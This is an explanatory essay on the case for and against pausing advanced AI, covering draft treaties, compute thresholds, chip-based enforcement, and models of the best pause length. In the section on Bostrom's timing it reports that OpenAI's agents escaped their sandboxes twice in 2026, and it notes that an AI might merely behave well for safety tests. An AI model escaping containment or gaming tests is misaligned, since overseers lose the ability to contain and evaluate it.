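This proposal leaves more room for deliberation than any of the others, since both scientists and the public would have to be persuaded. But it doesn't specify how to tell when they have been. If 90 per cent of experts agreed that a design was safe, supporters could call that a broad consensus and opponents could point to the other 10 per cent. Barnett expected open-ended conditions like this to produce an indefinite pause. Ordinary AI would continue, so by the time scientists agreed, most people might rely on it for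 their work and for much of their information, including information about whether to lift the ban.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that could enforce something similar. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 20 times the proposed limit. Countries would keep using existing models.

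The coalition would also require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A hidden group of chips just below the threshold would be of little use for breaking the ban, unless researchers found a way to train powerful models with far fewer calculations. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

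The treaty would restrict far more than superintelligence itself. Inspectors would monitor even fairly small groups of chips, and some computer scientists would have to stop publishing or change fields. This would still be much less intrusive than policing languages or family size. The treaty would also stop rivals' progress, which no company can do by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

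### The case against slowing down

Amodei rejects a full stop. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's other reasons are that he expects large benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks the objection about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country.

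A pause by one company is harder to defend. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that stops alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with effective checks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post supposes, as a rough estimate, that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. On those figures, stopping alone is a bad bet even for people who think the danger is terrible.

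The conclusion depends on how others respond. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, carrying on gives ⅓(80) + ⅔(60), or about a 67 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 per cent if it stops and nobody follows. But suppose stopping has a one in four chance of persuading everyone to join a shared pause, which raises the chance of a good outcome to 90 per cent. Stopping then gives ¼(90) + ¾(60), or 67.5 per cent, which is slightly better. The argument for carrying on also assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, who would dispute this.

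Others object to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expects large companies with large legal teams to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. This is a reasonable worry about any powerful agency, though Amodei would exempt smaller companies. It does not apply when a company decides to delay its own model.

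The US government has treated AI mainly as a race to win. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to remove policies that he saw as barriers to American leadership in AI, and that July the White House published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". By autumn 2026 the administration had accepted some concern about safety, but it left companies to address it. Scripps News reports that Anthropic and several others signed an agreement with Trump to police themselves.

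Amodei doubts that this is enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. The next Congress meets in January 2027, the month Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model.

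## How long a pause on advanced AI is worth keeping and can hold

If Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its safety work in January, it will have to decide whether another delay is worthwhile. A group of countries that paused AI would face the same decision repeatedly. A longer pause gives researchers more time to make AI safer, but it leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, including some that a safe superintelligence might remove. It also gives someone more time to secretly build AI that everyone else has agreed not to build.

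### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose people intend to build superintelligence eventually, and launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a. After one more year of safety research, the risk would be a′. The background risk, b, is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes during the pause. For simplicity, assume that a successful launch would remove this background risk.

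A launch today succeeds with probability 1 − a. If people wait, they have to survive the year and then launch successfully, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − a′). Waiting is better when

(1 − b)(1 − a′) > 1 − a,

which rearranges to

a − a′ > b(1 − a′).

So another year pays if the fall in AI risk is larger than the background risk multiplied by the chance of success after waiting.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests two values for b in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). The first is the average person's yearly risk of death, which is 0.75 per cent because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The second is humanity's yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he assumes is 0.1 per cent, or roughly 10 per cent a century.

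Suppose the first year of safety research lowers the AI risk by 3 percentage points, and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before.

| Year of waiting | AI risk at the end | Fall during the year (points) | Cost of the year at 0.75% background risk (points) | Cost at 0.1% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 3.00 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
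| 4 | 14.4% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 14.1% | 0.094 | 0.64 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 14.0% | 0.047 | 0.64 | 0.086 |

If humanity's background risk is 0.75 per cent, the pause should last three years, because the third year is just worth waiting for and the fourth isn't. At 0.1 per cent, it should last six years. If weaker AI systems made engineered pandemics more likely and raised the background risk to 0.5 per cent, the best length for the pause would drop back to three years.

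Even after the best length of wait, the risk in this example is about 14 per cent. The rule shows when more waiting would make things worse, but launching then may still be a frightening gamble. Binder used a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Waiting too long does much more harm when the background risk is high. If that risk is 0.75 per cent, an immediate launch gives an 80 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy success, a three-year wait gives 83.3 per cent, and a ten-year wait gives 79.8 per cent, slightly worse than no pause. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the best wait gives 85.4 per cent and a ten-year wait gives 85.1 per cent. People who care mainly about humanity's survival could therefore let a pause run several years past the best length without losing much.

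The rule covers only the next year, so it can give the wrong answer if progress comes late. Suppose research achieves nothing for nine years and then cuts the risk from 20 to 5 per cent in the tenth. Someone who applied the rule each year would launch at once, but waiting ten years would give a 94 per cent chance of success at the lower background risk and 88 per cent at the higher one. Applying the rule each year would also end the pause that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose long before it reduced the risk. They want to stop AI and first make some human beings clever enough to solve the safety problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the methods, create the people and then wait for them to do the work.

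A very low background risk doesn't by itself justify a very long pause. At a risk of one in a million a year, which is about what a 10,000-year reflection needs, the best pause in the table's example is still only 16 years, because by then safety research has almost nothing left to contribute. A pause of centuries makes sense only if people would still be learning something useful that late, as Ord and Dai believe they would be about moral questions.

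### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now and deliberately leaves out future generations. He compares humanity, which already loses about 170,000 people every day, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will be fatal without it.

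In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on the assumption about medicine. It also considers only average lifespan, and few people would risk their lives for a 3 per cent chance of living for centuries.

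Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. If p is the initial AI risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. The table applies his formula to an initial AI risk of 20 per cent, first with his death rate and then with Carlsmith's.

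| Yearly cut in the remaining AI risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, because waiting either achieves little or soon achieves what is needed. At speeds in between, the death rate can make an enormous difference to how long a pause is worth keeping. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent is too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why it differs from his own 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number, while Carlsmith's, if constant, would give the average person another 133 years. Neither constant rate fits because most people are fairly young and their risk of dying rises as they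 age. Carlsmith's rate is better for a pause of a few years but becomes less accurate over decades, so the 11.4 years in the table is probably somewhat too long.

In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they put less value on the extra centuries of life. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better, their impatience can favour an earlier launch. The old and the sick should want to launch sooner than the young and healthy. Not everyone feels as the model predicts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, writes at the age of 58 that he worries about AI killing him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in the present circumstances.

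The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use it in their research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower work. So he would move quickly until such a system exists and then be ready to pause for months or perhaps a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes developers can contain the system while they study it, which is a risky assumption because OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes twice in 2026.

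### What future generations add

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people a "morally glaring omission" when considering a risk to humanity's entire future. He also doubts that Bostrom's model describes the interests of living people correctly, because it implies that they should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and almost nobody is.

Once future generations count, the average person's risk of death matters less than the 0.1 per cent background chance of losing everything. Carlsmith thinks research could easily reduce the AI risk by more than that each year, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". Bostrom doesn't dispute this. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's future too but set it aside, and that anyone choosing a timeline would have to consider it.

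Carlsmith also criticises people on his own side of the argument who would pause even if the AI risk were 1 per cent or less, or who would resume only after a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, about ten years of pausing would cancel the entire possible benefit of removing a 1 per cent AI risk. He thinks people should keep weighing the benefits of pausing for another year against the drawbacks, instead of waiting until an absolute standard is met.

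His estimate of several years assumes that everyone obeys the pause and that people end it sensibly. He thinks the hardest questions arise when those assumptions fail.

### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading company stops and a secret project continues with a tenth of the company's compute, the project catches up once the requirement has fallen to a tenth, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings, or just over two years. A project with a hundredth of the company's compute needs 6.6 halvings, or nearly four and a half years.

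Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. AI systems that do research could shorten it, while a pause would probably lengthen it, because fewer people would work on the problem and they would have less compute for experiments.

| Compute needed halves every | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
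| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 24 months, if a pause slowed research severely | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

The hidden project would only have reached the level at which the leader stopped. It might need much longer to build something catastrophic, unless the leader stopped just short of that point. This is a reason to pause early, contrary to Bostrom's advice to pause late.

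The table also assumes that the project's computing power stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Compute would keep growing during the pause even if both countries obeyed the rules, so a secret project would reach the frozen frontier sooner. If a project's compute doubled every year while the compute needed to match the frontier halved every eight months, a project that started with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 1.3 years, and one that started with a hundredth would catch up in 2.7, both well before the planned five-year pause ended.

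Legal limits on compute go out of date as developers find ways to get the same performance with less compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a single H100 could do the work of those 16 after two years and eight months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. That would keep the limit effective, but inspectors would have to watch more people each time it fell.

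Carlsmith also worries that governments, though able to find a large data centre, can't easily tell whether a few scientists in another country are improving an algorithm. A surveillance system that could detect this would itself be frightening. He still thinks a large coalition could limit compute well enough to prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer. Those years would also be the most useful for safety research.

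### A pause built into the chips

A working paper of October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere is more optimistic. It proposes a "hardwired pause", which would change which chips factories make. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, conclude that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly AI training becomes more efficient.

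The proposal relies on the difference between training a model and running an existing one, which is called inference. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that are good at inference but of little practical use for training. Some of these chips might have one approved model built permanently into the circuits. Companies have little reason to buy such chips today, because a new model soon replaces the old one, but that would change during a pause. As factories produced the new chips, governments would phase out the old ones. People could keep using AI, and scientists could still use training chips for declared work in supervised centres.

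The supply chain for AI chips would make a pause easier to enforce. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German firm, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. A single machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to the version of the researchers' article published in Mint. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips because it would be too large and complex.

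Governments would still have to deal with the chips that companies already own. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian, a statistician, points out that buyers of expensive equipment report it to the tax authorities to claim deductions. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and he thinks it would be very hard to disguise such a run as something else. The same run on 1,000 chips would take 33 to 50 years.

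That comparison leaves out better algorithms. If they halved the compute needed every eight months, the owners of 1,000 hidden chips could spend three and a half years improving their methods and then finish the run in about a year. At that pace, a ten-year pause would have to keep every secret project below 1/32,768 of the leader's compute, or about three chips. If the halving took a year, the limit would be about 100 chips, and if it took two years, about 3,000. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if it greatly slows research on algorithms as well as controlling chips.

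A pause might well slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need training chips to test their ideas. But people could still use existing models to look for better algorithms, and a register of chips would have gaps. If inspectors found 99 per cent of a million chips, 10,000 would still be missing. A single project that got them all would have a tenth of the chips Astra needed, and even if the computing power required halved only every two years, it would have enough in under seven years. More likely, the missing chips would belong to many owners, and a project that bought them up would risk discovery.

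Carlsmith and the Berkeley researchers therefore disagree less than "a few years" and "a decade" suggest. Both expect control of chips to work for a while. The researchers are more confident that it will keep working, and they assume that the United States and China both want the pause and can verify each other's compliance. Fithian acknowledges that the verification tools are unfinished. In their article, the researchers add that governments may lose patience and that companies with approved models could become monopolies.

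The researchers take some hope from the history of nuclear weapons. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and others held back mainly because they trusted America to defend them. Four in more than half a century is fewer than many people expected, and the world has survived those failures, but a single failure might be enough to end a ban on superintelligence.

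### Approval in stages

Carlsmith would have developers ask for approval before each new level of capability. Regulators would set a standard for that level, developers would do the research needed to meet it, and the restrictions would apply again at the next level. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause that ends either with the problem solved or with a return to the race. If an illegal project were catching up, regulators might accept a lower standard, because waiting would have become more dangerous.

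This fits the stopping rule better than a fixed date, because the rule depends on how much each year of research achieves, which nobody knows in advance. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he adds safety tests to his model. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. A system's chance of failing each test equals its level of risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. If a system passes once, the average risk drops to about 20 per cent, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. A second pass lowers it to about 12 per cent, even if nobody has made the system any safer. Bostrom would therefore launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. This assumes that the AI isn't just behaving well for the tests.

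A full stop can still be useful as a first step because it is simpler. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary ban on improving frontier models as the easiest of four options. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The ban would last only until better rules allowed training to resume.

Within one country, staged approval could work much as it does for aircraft. A company would show a regulator why its next model was safe, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets and build no models of its own. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this. Staged approval is much harder between rival countries, because no inspector is neutral enough for both sides. If Chinese officials helped to judge an American model, the United States would expect its methods to reach Beijing, and perhaps a secret project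 there. The leading country would then lose its advantage, and the secret project would catch up sooner. The countries could avoid sharing secrets by approving no models, but then the pause could never end.

### Concentrated power and lost ground

Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. Countries that can't trust a common inspector might merge their work into one international project, or one country might use AI to gain overwhelming military superiority and force everyone else to stop. In either case, the people who decide whether AI is safe would also control the most powerful AI. A domestic regulator doesn't have this problem, and neither does a company that gives up some of its lead to spend more time on safety.

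He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and including sunset clauses. He also points out that unrestrained development could concentrate power in one company or government, and a pause might give people time to strengthen the checks on that power. Safety researchers are unlikely to forget what they learn during a pause, but those checks could weaken if a government used the same years to tighten its control.

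Restraint could also help authoritarian states if democracies lead in AI and agree to stop first. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives even people who care only about safety a reason to take this seriously. In its model, the leading country limits its own monthly risk and waits before using new models to help with research, much as Amodei proposes. When the other country keeps racing, these rules reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the world's overall risk of one.

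A country's best choice can still depend on what its rival does. Carlsmith imagines a country that expects a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither hurries. Suppose it values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, and a shared one at 70. If the rival holds back, racing is worth ½(100) = 50 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so the country should wait. If the rival races, waiting is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, while racing with an even chance of coming first is worth ½(50) + ½(16) = 33, so the country should race. Each country does best by copying the other, so leaders who announce that cooperation is hopeless make it less likely.

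In the example, the country would race even against a rival that waited if it valued a shared future below about 56. A government that didn't believe in the danger would race too, and Carlsmith thinks this is a real possibility. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

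### How the option to pause could disappear

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that if governments wait for stronger evidence of danger before imposing a pause, they may no longer be able to impose one. Matthew Barnett, by contrast, feared that a pause might never end.

He describes three main ways governments could lose the option to stop AI. Powerful chips could spread to so many owners that nobody can find them all. Better algorithms could let people train dangerous models on a few chips. Or someone could release a catastrophically dangerous model, which people would copy and keep. Each would be practically irreversible, and the first two could result from ordinary sales and research, without anyone deciding to give up the option. People might not notice when it was gone. If there were a 10 per cent chance of losing the option each year, the chance of losing it within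 five years would be 41 per cent. If there were also a one in five chance that governments would want to stop AI by then, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that they would want to stop it but be unable to.

Option value is a reason to act early here, though it is usually a reason to wait before an irreversible step. But Barnett is asking governments to prepare for a pause, which they could do without starting one. The controls in *The Closing Window* include tracking new chips, moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres and checking that nobody uses them for forbidden training. Barnett thinks governments could preserve the option of a pause at a relatively small cost today. Carlsmith, who calls this "building the brakes", thinks the case for it is quite strong.

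Preparation has its own dangers. Bostrom shares Matthew Barnett's fears of a police state and an endless pause, and suggests that people might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer putting off getting into cold water. Officials who have the means to stop AI may also use them too early, and if nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later when they need to. Still, a government can abolish a register of chips far more easily than it can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

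Delay would also make any later pause more intrusive. Under Barnett's plan, people could keep running today's models freely, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. Once catastrophically dangerous models existed, inspectors would have to check what people were running as well as what they were training, and monitor even small groups of chips. A government that waited too long might still be able to impose a pause, but it would have to watch many more of its citizens to do so.
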